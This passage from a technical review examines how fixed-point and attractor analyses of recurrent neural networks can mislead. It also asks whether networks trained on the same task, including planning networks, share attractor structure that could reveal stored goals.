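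In the corridor example, an analyst could easily mistake a ghost for a held target. If the animal's network stored the memory of one of the doors by passing a ghost that lasts 44 steps, it would lose that memory just before the end of the 50-step corridor. The same ghost would last long enough in a 30-step corridor.

The obvious test is to start the network at the candidate point, keep the input as it is during the task, and run it for several times the length of a trial. A short run isn't enough, because a unit that starts at the ghost at 0.711 is still at 0.67 after 10 steps but has crossed zero after 24. A stricter threshold for q also helps, but if a ghost in this unit only just passed a threshold of 10^-8, the unit would still leave it after about 220 steps. The analyst should also record the network's speed during normal trials, since a slow point that the network never approaches doesn't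 help explain how it performs the task.

### Deviations that grow before they fade

Even at a true, stable fixed point, the eigenvalues can give the wrong impression of what happens to a disturbance. Suppose the Jacobian has the rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, which suggests that every deviation fades with a time constant of 9.5 steps. A push of (1, 0) does. But after a push of (0, 1), the second unit keeps feeding the first while its own value decays. After k steps, the value of the first unit is

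5k × 0.9^(k−1)

This rises through 5, 9 and 12.2 to a peak of 19.4 after nine or ten steps, and it doesn't fall below 1 until step 55.

The error here comes from summarizing the Jacobian by its eigenvalues, not from the linear rule, since the Jacobian includes the connection of strength 5. Eigenvalues fully describe growth and decay only if the eigenvectors are at right angles to one another. If they are not, the matrix is called non-normal.

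Non-normality seems to be common in trained networks. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports at least a small amount of it in every network after training, including those that started with normal weight matrices. But random pushes may not reveal its effects. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) cites a result that only 9% of the directions considered lead to amplification.

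This kind of growth can hide a real target. If the light in the corridor example gave the network a push of (0, 1), the first unit's value after fifty steps would still be 1.4 times the size of the original push, which is large enough to steer by. An analyst who looked only at the eigenvalues would expect just 0.5% of the push to remain, and would conclude that the network no longer held information about the door.

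Linearization can also make a stored target look more stable than it is. A push of 0.05 to the second unit grows into a deviation of 0.97 in the first, as long as the linear rule holds. If the basin boundary is 0.9 away, the push could move the state into another basin even though every eigenvalue at the attractor is below 1.

The largest singular value of J^k is the largest factor by which any small deviation can grow in k steps. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) uses the continuous-time version of this measure in a model with two interacting populations of neurons. In that model, when non-normality is large and the eigenvalues are held constant, the maximum growth rises in proportion to the non-normality. In the example, changing the 5 to a 10 likewise doubles the peak to 38.7 and leaves both eigenvalues at 0.9.

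However, the singular value measures the effect of the worst possible push, which the network may never receive. To learn how a particular cue affects the network, we have to follow the deviation it causes, using J^k J_in as before.

An analyst can also multiply the Jacobians along a real trajectory instead of using the one at a fixed point. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the product's largest singular value, divided by the number of steps. For the example matrix, it is 0.33 per step over nine steps, even though the long-run rate is −0.105. Marraffa and colleagues used these exponents to locate the boundary between the two choices in the context network, because neighbouring states on opposite sides of a boundary separate quickly. But states within one basin can also separate for a while, as they do for the example matrix, so the analyst still has to simulate the network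 from both states until it settles.

### Inputs that change

Linearizing at zero input can fail badly when the actual input is large. At the upper attractor of the one-unit memory, the slope with respect to the input is 0.083. The linear rule predicts that an input of −0.6 will shift the unit by 0.05 at first and by 0.06 eventually, leaving it at 0.90. But this input removes the upper fixed point, so the unit falls to the lower one.

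Much smaller inputs can have this effect if the attractors are weak. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, studied the unit with a feedback weight of 1.01, whose two attractors at zero input are at ±0.17. An input of only about 0.0007 is enough to remove one of them. They drove the unit with random inputs of three different maximum sizes:

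| Largest input | What the unit does |
|---|---|
| 0.0006 | Follows one of two separate paths, depending on where it started |
| 0.01 | Ends up on the same path from every start, and switches between the ghosts of the two attractors |
| 0.05 | Ends up on the same path from every start, and wanders around 0 |

An analyst who examined this unit only at zero input would report a permanent one-bit memory in all three cases. In the middle case, the unit's position depends on recent inputs and no longer on where it started, but the report would still seem correct because the unit spends long periods near one old attractor or the other. If the two attractors represented two doors, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the unit stores a goal of reaching one of them.

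The opposite mistake is to miss a target that the network holds only while some input continues. For example, the one-unit memory with weight 2 could have a permanent bias of −0.6 and receive a task cue that adds 0.6 for the whole trial. While the cue is on, b is 0 and the unit stores one bit at ±0.9575, but only the lower state exists when the cue is off. A search at zero input would find that one resting state and miss the memory, although the network stores its target reliably during the task.

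If the input is constant for long periods, the remedy is to repeat the fixed-point search for each input value. Linearizing around a typical input as well as a typical state also helps. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* does this with separate Jacobians for the two. Neither approach is enough if the input changes faster than the network can settle, because the fixed points then only show where the state would go if the input stopped changing.

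Ceni and colleagues instead count the network's stable responses to an entire input sequence and call this number the echo index. One can estimate it by starting copies of the network from many different states, giving them all the same inputs, and counting the distinct trajectories that remain. An index of 1 means that the starting state eventually stops affecting the trajectory, while an index of 2 means that the network can store one bit, even if its state never stops changing.

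They applied this to a 500-unit network that receives two varying signals and must output one of them, depending on whether the last control pulse was "on" or "off". Without further control pulses, copies started from 100 random states each converged to one of two moving trajectories, one for each setting. The network clearly retains the last instruction, and the analysis did not require its state to stop changing.

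Ceni and colleagues also proved that sufficiently small inputs preserve the responses that come from strongly attracting fixed points, while large inputs generally leave only one response. For inputs of intermediate size, order matters too. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) shows that the number of responses can depend on the minimum and maximum number of times each input repeats in a row. For example, the one-unit memory recovers from 11 consecutive inputs of −0.6 but not from 12.

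An echo index therefore applies only to inputs like those in the test. The count can also be wrong if the sample of starting states misses a small basin or the runs are too short. In another of Ceni and colleagues' examples, two copies that started 10^-11 apart stayed together for about 230 steps before they separated and moved towards different responses. The test also requires giving every copy the same inputs, which is impossible if the network's own actions determine its inputs.

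### Chaining linear steps

An analyst who replaces a whole network with linear rules has to choose a fixed point to linearize around at every step. Analysts usually choose the nearest one, but this can be inaccurate between fixed points. For example, when the one-unit memory with b = 0 is at 0.45, the rule around 0 gives a next value of 0.90, and the rule around 0.9575 gives 0.87. The actual next value is 0.72.

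Errors like this also build up, mostly along the directions that store information. If each linear step adds the same small error, old errors along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.166 fade so quickly that the total never exceeds 1.2 times the one-step error. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.999, the total after 175 steps is about 160 times the one-step error, or typically about 12 times if the errors are random and partly cancel. This helps explain why the linearized review classifiers of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, whose slowest eigenvalue was about 0.999, predicted single steps well but whole reviews badly.

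Linearization error can vary between operations in the same network. Sussillo and Barak replaced their moving-average network with a chain of linear rules based on 2,000 slow points. When a new pulse arrives, this network has to store it and move the previous pulse into the slot that held the one before. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse but 0.074 for moving the previous one. A linear model can therefore be accurate about how information enters a memory but inaccurate about what happens to it there.

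Smith and colleagues address both problems with their Jacobian switching model. A second, feed-forward network computes the point to linearize around from the current state, and the linear model uses the original network's Jacobians at that point. They train both networks together, with penalties that push these points towards fixed points and keep the linear model's states close to the original network's.

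The switching model was compared with the standard method on the three-bit memory task and a version of the context task, with ten training runs for each method. The test conditions favoured the standard method, which received the network's true state before every prediction, while the switching model had to run through the whole 25-step trial on its own. The switching model still had a much lower average error on both tasks.

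Some of this gain came from changing the network. On the three-bit task, ordinary training produced stable fixed points with saddles between them, while joint training produced eight marginally stable states, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained network, its fixed points also changed to this marginally stable arrangement. On the context task, joint training made little difference to the fixed points.

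The method is therefore better suited to building a network that is easy to analyze than to explaining an existing one. An analyst could try freezing the original weights and training only the part that chooses the expansion points, but the linear model would then have to approximate whatever dynamics the network already had. If it failed, that would suggest that switching between linear rules is a poor description of that network.

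Smith and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey that made reaches through 108 mazes and target arrangements. The model used the same linear rule at every moment of every trial. A single linear rule can't have a separate attractor for each reach, so the differences between reaches must come from their starting states.

By contrast, Jamkhandi and colleagues found fixed points clustered by reach direction, though in different recordings. Training the model jointly with its linear part favours dynamics that linear rules can describe, which could have removed separate attractors. However, Smith and colleagues found a similar fixed-point structure when they trained the model without the linear part. For these reaches, at least, the monkey's intended movement could be stored in the starting state rather than where the activity settles.

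## Do networks that do the same task share the same fixed points?

The two models of monkey reaching differ in whether each intended movement has its own attractor. If a network can hold a target with or without attractors, attractors are harder to use as a test for goals. A signature is informative only if it is usually present in networks that hold a target and usually absent from networks that don't.

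Suppose 90% of networks that hold a target have a pair of attractors, and 30% of other networks do too. Finding a pair then triples the odds that a network holds a target, and finding none divides them by seven. If only 50% of target-holding networks have a pair, finding none lowers the odds by less than a third. The test therefore depends on how consistently target-holding networks share these attractors, which is why the multiple realizability that Rajcic and Søgaard raised matters in practice.

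### Thousands of networks on three tasks

The main evidence for agreement comes from *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019). They trained a simple recurrent network and three gated designs, including the LSTM and the GRU. They also varied the activation function (tanh or ReLU), the number of units and the strength of the penalty on large weights, which gave 96 configurations. They trained each configuration from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the three-bit memory, the sine waves and a version of the context task in which the network outputs a running total.

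They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by finding the linear transformation that best aligned two networks' responses to the same inputs. The geometry depended heavily on the networks' design and activation function. On the context task, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks.

The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit memory, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it moved to. They then drew a graph for each network, with fixed points as nodes and arrows weighted by how often each transition occurred. The graph did not depend on where the points lay in state space. The graphs were very similar across all four designs. On the sine-wave task, networks had one unstable fixed point per frequency, as Sussillo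 and Barak's did. On the context task, all the designs had approximate lines of fixed points. The simple networks stored the total along one direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated networks spread it over many such directions.

However, the graph comparison works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded networks that didn't have the most common number. Fewer than 10% were discarded, but these were the most likely to have learned a different solution. The searches also accepted slow points, so two networks whose lines look identical could have different flows along them.

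The study also gives a reason for caution about inferring goals from fixed points. None of its three tasks requires the network to bring about an outcome, yet nearly all the networks had the expected fixed points. If attractors are as common in networks that only remember something as in networks that hold a target, finding them does not help distinguish the two.

### Why ordinary training produces similar networks

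Some of this agreement may come from the training method. In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained 500 networks on the MemoryPro task, with initial weights ranging from very small to large enough to make the activity chaotic. The networks typically ended up with a ring of fixed points whatever the size of their initial weights.

To explain this, Hazelden and colleagues split the effect of a training step on the network's activity into three stages:

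δz = −P K P*(error)

P* carries the output errors back through time, K turns them into a weight change and its immediate effect on the dynamics, and P carries that effect forward through the trial. In a simple recurrent network, K has at most as many effective dimensions as the inputs and the activity combined, and it had only about seven even in networks that started out chaotic. Because K has so few dimensions, each training step changes the activity in only a few directions. This explains well why trained activity is low-dimensional, but it doesn't fully explain why the networks settle on fixed points, because a limit cycle is also low-dimensional.

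The amount of agreement also depends on the task and the network. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks. They fitted a linear next-step rule to each network's activity and measured how much these rules differed. Harder tasks, larger networks and penalties that simplified the weights all made the dynamics more alike. So did stronger feature learning, in which training reshapes the network's internal activity instead of relying on the activity its random initial weights produce.

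But networks with similar dynamics did not necessarily behave alike. When Huang and colleagues tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training, those with stronger feature learning differed more from one another in accuracy, perhaps because they had overfitted. This matters for detecting goals because whether a system is pursuing a target shows mainly in how it responds to unfamiliar conditions.

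### Networks that remember without fixed points

To find out whether other solutions exist, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* trained networks to differ from earlier ones. The method first trains a reference network in the ordinary way. It then trains a second network on the same task with an added penalty:

total loss = task error + λ × similarity

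The similarity is how accurately a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the map predicted in the other direction, the new network could keep a copy of the old solution and reduce the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. The measure ignores the part of the activity that determines the output, since any two networks that solve the task must share it. A third network has to differ from both of the earlier ones.

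On the context task, all 40 ordinary networks developed the familiar two lines of fixed points. The first penalized network oscillated instead. It had unstable fixed points but didn't use them directly to store the running total, and none had the eigenvalues near 1 that a line attractor requires. The context determined the shape of its trajectories rather than the region of state space they occupied.

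On the three-bit memory task, the first penalized network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight outputs. The second had a fixed point for each output, but all eight were unstable. Both networks still tracked the bits, with small imperfections in their outputs.

On MemoryPro, a line of unstable fixed points replaced the ring. During the memory period, the activity rotated, and the direction in state space that encoded the angle rotated with it, so the angle stayed encoded even though the activity kept changing.

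Suppose, for example, that a network has two pairs of units, and the activity of each pair moves like a clock hand, turning by 30 degrees at every step. The hands point the same way if the stored bit is 1 and opposite ways if it is 0. Both hands keep turning, but the angle between them stays the same. The network's only fixed point is where both hands have zero length, whichever bit is stored.

This also makes the bit hard to read with a linear probe. Such a probe adds up the four activities with fixed weights, but half a turn reverses the sign of every activity without changing the bit. If the two values are equally common, no linear probe can be right more than 75% of the time over a full turn. A probe that multiplies each coordinate of one hand by the matching coordinate of the other and adds the products gets exactly 1 or −1 at every step. Similarly, a linear decoder could identify the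 context accurately in ordinary networks, but the first penalized network, and to a lesser extent the second, needed a nonlinear decoder for similar accuracy.

The proof in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* applies only when activity and memory content correspond almost one to one. These networks don't contradict it, because in a rotating code many different states represent the same content.

The ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they were trained on, but some of the penalized networks did better under other conditions. The second penalized network was moderately more accurate on the context task when the inputs were very noisy, and it handled longer trials. It also did slightly better on the three-bit memory task at high noise. On MemoryPro, the first penalized network did much better when the noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, but worse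 when the memory period was short. So at least some of the penalized networks are working alternatives to the usual solution rather than damaged copies of it. But the experiment included only two penalized networks for each task, which is too few to show how common such solutions are.

### How rare are the exceptions?

For simple memory tasks, the unusual networks seem to have appeared largely because the researchers penalized the usual ones. This explanation is less convincing when a network has to time its response, given what *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* found with over 35,000 networks and no similarity penalty. Most of these networks had to remember which of two cues they had seen, wait, and then respond.

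At short delays, some networks waited by passing through slow points, but longer delays and higher learning rates favoured limit cycles. In the paper's simplified models, limit cycles tolerate long delays better than slow points do, because doubling the delay reduces the highest workable learning rate for limit cycles by a factor of only four to eight. One network had a line of slow points early in training and a limit cycle later.

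A small change to the task had an even larger effect. When the networks had to return to zero output after responding, those that learned the task used limit cycles instead of slow points. This makes sense because the state has to leave the answer after reaching it, and a limit cycle carries it away without further input. The two mechanisms behave alike during a trial, so an analyst would have to run the network past the end of the trial to tell them apart.

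Networks trained the same way on the same task can still learn different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms and found three mechanisms. A network could use a different group of neurons for each rhythm. It could shift the average activity of all its neurons, which moved it close to a different unstable fixed point. Or it could change the timing between neurons so that their oscillations cancelled out in the output while each neuron kept oscillating. The combination of mechanisms varied from run to run.

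Fixed-point analysis explained the shift in average activity well in the one network where the researchers examined it closely. The unstable eigenvalues at its two fixed points predicted rhythms of 27.7 and 34.4 Hz, and the network produced 26.6 and 32.0 Hz when it ran freely. The method is less suited to finding cancellation, which depends on how the output combines neurons that are all still active.

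Earlier work had found this kind of variety. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) trained networks with FORCE, which corrects a network's output while it runs. On one memory task, some networks stored the memory at separate fixed points, some along a slow manifold leading to a single fixed point, some on a limit cycle, and some with a mixture of fixed points and cycles. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorted the solutions to each of its tasks into a few types, partly by testing how networks extrapolated beyond their training.

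### Same line, different mechanism

Networks can also share fixed points and still compute differently. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats on a version of the context task with sounds, in which the rats had to judge either where most of the pulses came from or whether most were high or low in pitch.

The analysis assumes a line attractor. The lasting effect of a pulse is then s·i, where s is the selection vector and i is the displacement the pulse causes. A relevant pulse must have a larger effect than an irrelevant one, so either s or i has to change with the context. In the earlier two-unit example, s changed. The network could instead keep s at (1, 1) and change i from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The pulse's effect would still fall from 2 to 0, and the line of fixed points would be the same.

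Pagan and colleagues split the second option into changes in i along the line and changes at right angles to it, which gives three components in all. The rats all performed well but varied widely in how they combined these components. Networks trained by gradient descent occupied only one corner of the range compatible with the recordings, so agreement among such networks is weak evidence that other learners will solve the task the same way.

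### Training under other pressures

The reply about rarity also depends on networks being trained under the usual pressures. Every configuration in the 2019 comparison penalized large weights, and gradient descent tends to favour small weights even without a penalty. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies networks under pressure to keep activity low instead, as in a brain that has to save energy.

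They began with a linear network that must reproduce a number after a delay. If only the weights are penalized and the delay is long enough, the best solution is a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor. If only activity is penalized, a nearly optimal solution is a long chain of units that passes on a faint signal and amplifies it just in time for the response. With N units and a delay of τ, the activity penalty is about πτ/N, so a longer chain can make it as small as desired.

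The saving has a price in sensitivity to noise. Let x(t) be the activity that an input of 1 leaves at time t, and let q(t) describe how strongly a small push to each unit at that time would change the final output. If the network reproduces its input correctly, then

q(t)·x(t) = 1

throughout the delay. A memory stored at a size of 0.1 therefore makes the output at least ten times as sensitive to a push in the worst direction as the size of the push.

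Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off in tanh networks that had to store either +1 or −1. When small weights were the priority, the networks stored the two values at separate stable fixed points. Once the penalty on activity was large enough relative to the penalty on weights, the stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks relied on carefully timed transient activity. In their linear networks, under a strong activity penalty, the most active directions no longer had the most influence on the output, so an analyst who looked only at those directions could miss the memory.

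### What a search can and cannot show

If a network's state visits a pair of attractors during the task, and pushing it from one to the other changes the response, then the network uses them to store a choice, whether or not other networks work the same way. But the stored choice need not be a target, since attractors are also common in networks that have no target.

Failing to find a fixed point is weaker evidence than finding one, and its strength depends on how the network was trained. For an ordinary network on a simple memory task, a thorough search that finds no attractors or slow manifolds is fairly good evidence that the network has not stored a choice. This evidence is much weaker if the task requires precise timing or the training penalized activity. It would be weaker still if someone had trained the network to avoid the usual solution, because penalizing similarity alone was enough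 to remove the stable fixed points.

In the corridor example, the analyst could then compare the whole trajectories on left and right trials at matching times. A network that retains information about the door must keep the two trajectories separate, even if neither settles at a fixed point.

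## Do networks trained to plan use attractors to reach a goal?

Most of the networks discussed so far only had to remember something or give an answer. A network that plans has to choose a series of moves that leads to a good outcome, so representing where it is heading would be more useful. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) designed a recurrent network in which each stable state represents an entire route. They then trained ordinary recurrent networks to plan and looked for the same design inside them.

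The spacetime attractor is a network design proposed as a theory of the prefrontal cortex. When mice and monkeys have to carry out a sequence of actions, separate groups of their prefrontal neurons represent the different steps at the same time.

### A network that settles on a route

Each unit in the hand-built network stands for being at a particular location after a particular number of moves. For three locations and a plan two moves long, the network has three groups of three units, one each for the present, step 1 and step 2. The activity in each group adds up to 1, so we can read it as the probabilities of the agent being at each location at that step.

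The connections between groups reflect the map of the environment. If the agent can move from one location to another in a single step, the unit for the first location at one step and the unit for the second location at the next step excite each other. The group for the present step receives the agent's current location as input. Each later group receives the rewards that will be available at its own step, so a location can be worth visiting at one time and not at another.

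Apart from noise and some numerical limits, the activity r of the unit for location i at step δ follows

τ dz_δi/dt = −z_δi + βR_δi + log Σ_j A_ij r_(δ−1)j + log Σ_k A_ki r_(δ+1)k

r_δi = exp(z_δi) / Σ_j exp(z_δj)

Here R_δi is the reward and β, usually 9, is its weight. A_ij is 1 if the agent can move from j to i in one step and 0 otherwise, and τ sets the speed of the network. At a fixed point, the activity is proportional to a product of three terms:

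r_δi ∝ exp(βR_δi) × Σ_j A_ij r_(δ−1)j × Σ_k A_ki r_(δ+1)k

A location's activity depends on how rewarding the location is, how easily the agent can get there from the previous step, and how well it leads on to the next one. If any of the three is close to zero, the location gets almost no activity.

Take three rooms in a row: left, middle and right. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room. It starts on the left, and there is a reward for being on the right at step 2, for which exp(βR) is 10. Everywhere else, exp(βR) is 1. If we give all rooms equal activity at both future steps and then apply the product rule repeatedly, the network settles as follows:

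| Update | Step 1 (left, middle, right) | Step 2 (left, middle, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.17, 0.83, 0 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.75 |
| At rest | 0.16, 0.84, 0 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.81 |

At the first update, the network stops representing the right room at step 1 because the agent can't get there in one move. The middle room's representation strengthens relative to the left room's because the middle room leads to all three rooms at step 2, while the left room leads to only two. The reward also shifts the representation of step 2 towards the right room, which further strengthens the middle room at the next update. The network ends up representing the route left, middle, right.

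These activities only approximate probabilities. There are five possible routes, and if the rewarded one has ten times the weight of each of the others, the exact probabilities are 0.86 for the middle room at step 1 and 0.71 for the right room at step 2. With a reward of 1 and β at its usual value of 9, both activities would be above 0.999.

The network can also have several stable routes for the same input. Suppose the agent starts in the middle room, and both end rooms offer a reward of 1 at steps 1, 2 and 3. Going left and staying there is then as good as going right and staying there. A tie between left and right at every step is an unstable fixed point. If left has a small lead of x at all three steps, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two activities, the lead grows. Step 2 receives support from the steps on both sides, so its lead becomes 2x after one update. Steps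 1 and 3 receive support for left only from step 2, so their leads reach 2x one update later. The lead therefore doubles every two updates until the network settles on one route.

Simulations by Jensen and colleagues show the same competition. In a maze with two equally good routes, the network settled on either one, without a strong bias over 1,000 runs. When one route was shorter, the network reliably chose it unless it started close to the longer route, in which case it stayed there. A hand-built planner of this kind can therefore get stuck on an inferior plan.

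After the network settles, the agent makes the first move of the route. The plan then shifts by one group, so the location planned for step 2 becomes the location planned for step 1.

### What the trained networks learned

To find out whether training produces this design, Jensen and colleagues trained five networks of 800 ReLU units on a task they call the reward landscape. The agent makes six moves on a 4-by-4 grid with walls between some locations. Every location has a separate random reward between −1 and 1 at each step, so giving up a reward now can lead to a larger one later. Before moving, the agent stays still for a planning phase of 50 to 70 network updates, while the network receives the full reward schedule. The network then loses access to the schedule and has to choose the moves from memory.

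The networks learned to copy the moves of an optimal agent. Training penalised only errors in the next move, high activity and large weights, so it did not directly require the networks to represent later moves. They could in principle have solved the task without representing a route. If an agent knows the time, its location and the most total reward it could still collect from each location at each time, it only has to pick the best neighbouring location at every step.

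Jensen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the agent's future locations from the hidden state. The current location already limits where the agent can go next, so a probe could do fairly well even if the network had no plan. To prevent this, they trained the probe without any trials in which the agent was currently at a certain location, then tested it on those trials. The probes still predicted future locations, and did so better than they recovered past ones. A probe trained at one time to predict the location two moves ahead also worked at other times, as we'd expect if the plan shifts by one step after every move.

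The networks' weights provide more direct evidence. Jensen and colleagues found a direction in state space for each combination of location and future step, then used the recurrent weights to calculate how strongly these directions influence one another. The connections between consecutive steps closely matched the map of the maze, with a correlation of 0.91 (SD 0.07), compared with 0.72 (SD 0.06) for the maps of other mazes.

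The comparison with other mazes matters because all the mazes share the same grid. Whatever the walls, 192 of the 256 ordered pairs of locations are too far apart for a single move, so a network that had learned only the grid would still match every map fairly well. The difference between 0.91 and 0.72 shows that the networks had learned where the walls were in their own maze. As the design predicts, the input for the current location also went to the directions for the present, and the input for each step's rewards went to the directions for that step.

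The evidence that this is the only solution that works is weaker. Networks with fewer than about 300 units didn't represent the future explicitly and did worse on the task. Jensen and colleagues conclude from this that gradient descent doesn't readily find other solutions, but these networks may be too small for any good solution. A better test would be to train large networks with a penalty for similarity to the usual solution, a method that has produced alternatives on simpler tasks.

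Networks can also learn to plan in mazes they have never seen. Jensen and colleagues changed the walls on every trial and gave the networks the wall positions as input. After training, these networks did nearly as well as networks that had learned a single maze. The networks trained with changing walls represented future moves between pairs of locations instead of future locations. The input for a wall inhibited the moves that would pass through it, so the same weights could produce different routes as the walls changed.

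### Pushing the network onto another route

Probes and weights can't show whether the represented route is stable, so Jensen and colleagues ran a perturbation test similar to earlier ones on attractors in animals' brains. They set up a maze with two good four-move routes from one corner to the same location. The agent would receive a reward of 1 at each of the three intermediate locations on the better route, and 0.7 at each of those on the other.

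After a trained network had settled on the better of two routes, the researchers pushed its activity towards a single location on the other route for 100 updates. Weak pushes had little effect, but strong ones switched the network to the whole of the other route, including locations that they had not pushed it towards. Pushes of a similar size in random directions did little.

When a strong push ended, the hand-built network stayed on the new route, but the trained network returned to the original one. Jensen and colleagues conclude that without a push, the trained network has only one stable fixed point, which may make it less likely to get stuck on a worse plan. The trained network's return is good evidence that the new route isn't stable, but it doesn't rule out attractors elsewhere in state space.

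The one-unit memory can behave in the same way. With a permanent bias of 0.6, it has only its upper fixed point. A steady push of −0.3 leaves it there. A push of −1.2 brings the sum of bias and push to −0.6, where only the lower fixed point exists, so the unit switches. When the push ends, it returns to the upper state. A system can therefore switch abruptly under a strong push even if it has only one attractor without the push.

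The researchers perturbed the network at the end of planning, when the reward schedule was presumably still on, so the schedule determined which route was stable. A fixed-point search would probably return one route under one schedule and a different route under another, just as the heating controller's hidden state had a different fixed point for each room temperature. To show that the fixed points represent plans, an analyst would have to vary the rewards and check that the stable route changed with them.

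### Networks that reach a goal without representing a route

Jensen and colleagues also trained networks on two simpler tasks. In one, the agent had to reach a goal that stayed in place during each trial but changed between trials. In the other, the goal moved during the trial, and the agent had to intercept it. The networks received the goal's location for every step in advance.

These networks learned their tasks but did not reliably represent the future explicitly. Jensen and colleagues tried both tasks with reward input that stayed on throughout the trial and with reward input that switched off when the agent started to move. Only the network that had to intercept a moving goal from memory represented its future locations in a way that generalized to new starting points. Even that network probably hadn't learned the full spacetime attractor, since it failed badly on the reward landscape.

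This is a serious problem for using route attractors to detect goals. Networks trained to go to a fixed place were less likely to have the expected structure than networks trained to collect random rewards from a changing landscape, even though going to a fixed place is a much clearer example of pursuing a goal. The absence of this structure is therefore little reason to conclude that a network has no goal.

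Probes could still decode from the simpler networks whether the agent would visit a given location at some point in the trial, though not when. This would be enough to remember a stationary goal. A search for a stored target should therefore include probes for the destination alone, since a network may store it without storing the steps on the way.

Efficiency seems to explain the difference. The networks trained on the reward landscape could also solve the simpler tasks, but they had larger weights and higher activity than networks trained on those tasks alone. Training penalized both, so it favoured solutions with smaller weights and lower activity whenever they were good enough. This agrees with Qian and Pehlevan's finding that, for memory, penalties on activity removed stable fixed points.

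A network that plans explicitly may not do so by settling into a stable state. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built an agent that plans by sampling imagined sequences of actions and learns when planning is worth the time. Searching for a single stable state that contains the whole route could miss these plans.

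### What the reviewers questioned

eLife published a version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* in March 2026 with two anonymous reviews, and a revised version in October. One reviewer doubted that the design was an attractor network, because the simulations had few time steps and the units had long time constants. If a network responds slowly, its activity can look stable because it hasn't had time to change.

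The methods in the revised paper resolve much of this for the hand-built network. That network ran for 400 updates before each move, with a time constant of 50 updates, and the simulations of its stable routes lasted 1,200 updates. In the perturbation test, the trained network ran undisturbed for 100 updates between the normal planning phase and the push. This is reasonable evidence for a stable state during planning, but it comes from one arrangement of rewards.

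The other reviewer asked whether routes persist without continuous input. In the hand-built network, they don't. When Jensen and colleagues removed the rewards after the network had settled, the plan spread out into a vague prediction of staying near the starting point. The same happens in the three rooms, where removing the reward lowers the activity for the right room at step 2 from 0.81 to 0.22. The revised paper states that the fixed points depend on sustained inputs. The objection therefore holds in that the connections determine which routes are possible, but a particular route needs the inputs to stay in place.

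The trained networks are different, because they have to keep the plan after the reward schedule disappears. When movement starts, they transfer it from one set of directions in state space to another. The plan can't be a fixed point during the moves, because it has to advance one step every ten updates. The networks learn this timing instead of receiving a signal after each move. They clearly retain the plan, but the perturbation test doesn't show that the plan is stable while they carry it out.

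Both reviewers questioned the reward inputs, and one suspected that these already contained most of the plan. But the network still has to combine the rewards with the map of the three rooms. Suppose the agent starts in the middle room, the left room offers a reward of 0.5 at step 1, and the right room offers 1 at step 2. The agent should skip the first reward, because if it goes left it can't reach the right room in time. The trained networks' choices also followed the total reward available in the long run more closely than the immediate reward, so the networks were doing some of the planning themselves.

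The suspicion is more justified for the moving goal, where the input lists the target's location at every step and the network only has to find a way to meet it. In all the tasks, the network receives its goal from outside. Jensen and colleagues accept this limit and assume the rewards are known. They suggest that other brain areas could supply them, or that one spacetime attractor could set the goals for another.

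The reviewers also noted that the plans were short. In response to such concerns, the revised paper includes hand-built networks that reliably planned 15 moves ahead and sometimes 30. These networks had no noise and received no reward input for steps at which the agent could not yet have reached the goal. Two linked networks, one planning between regions and the other within them, allowed the agent to follow a route of 40 moves. The trained networks planned only six moves, so it is unclear whether training would produce the same structure for longer plans.

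The longer simulations also showed that the hand-built network could settle on a route that jumped straight from the start to the goal if the rewards were too strong or the connections too noisy. Such a state represents the right destination but no possible path to it, so the agent may be unable to follow a stable plan.

One reviewer asked whether any network trained on trials of a fixed length might develop some representation of future time. The simpler tasks partly answer this, since their trials also lasted at most six moves but most of the networks trained on them lacked a full representation of the future. The match between the weights and the maze is also more specific than a signal for elapsed time. However, *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes a different model, which infers actions from goals and sensory evidence and also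 represents several planned steps at once in nearly separate subspaces. Finding such subspaces is therefore not enough to identify a spacetime attractor.

### Is the stored plan a target?

There is strong evidence that the trained networks store a plan. After the reward schedule disappears, the move an agent needs to make from a given location may depend on rewards the network can no longer observe, and probes can decode where it will go. On the reward landscape, however, the plan is a list of places to be at particular times, and there may be no single place the agent is trying to reach.

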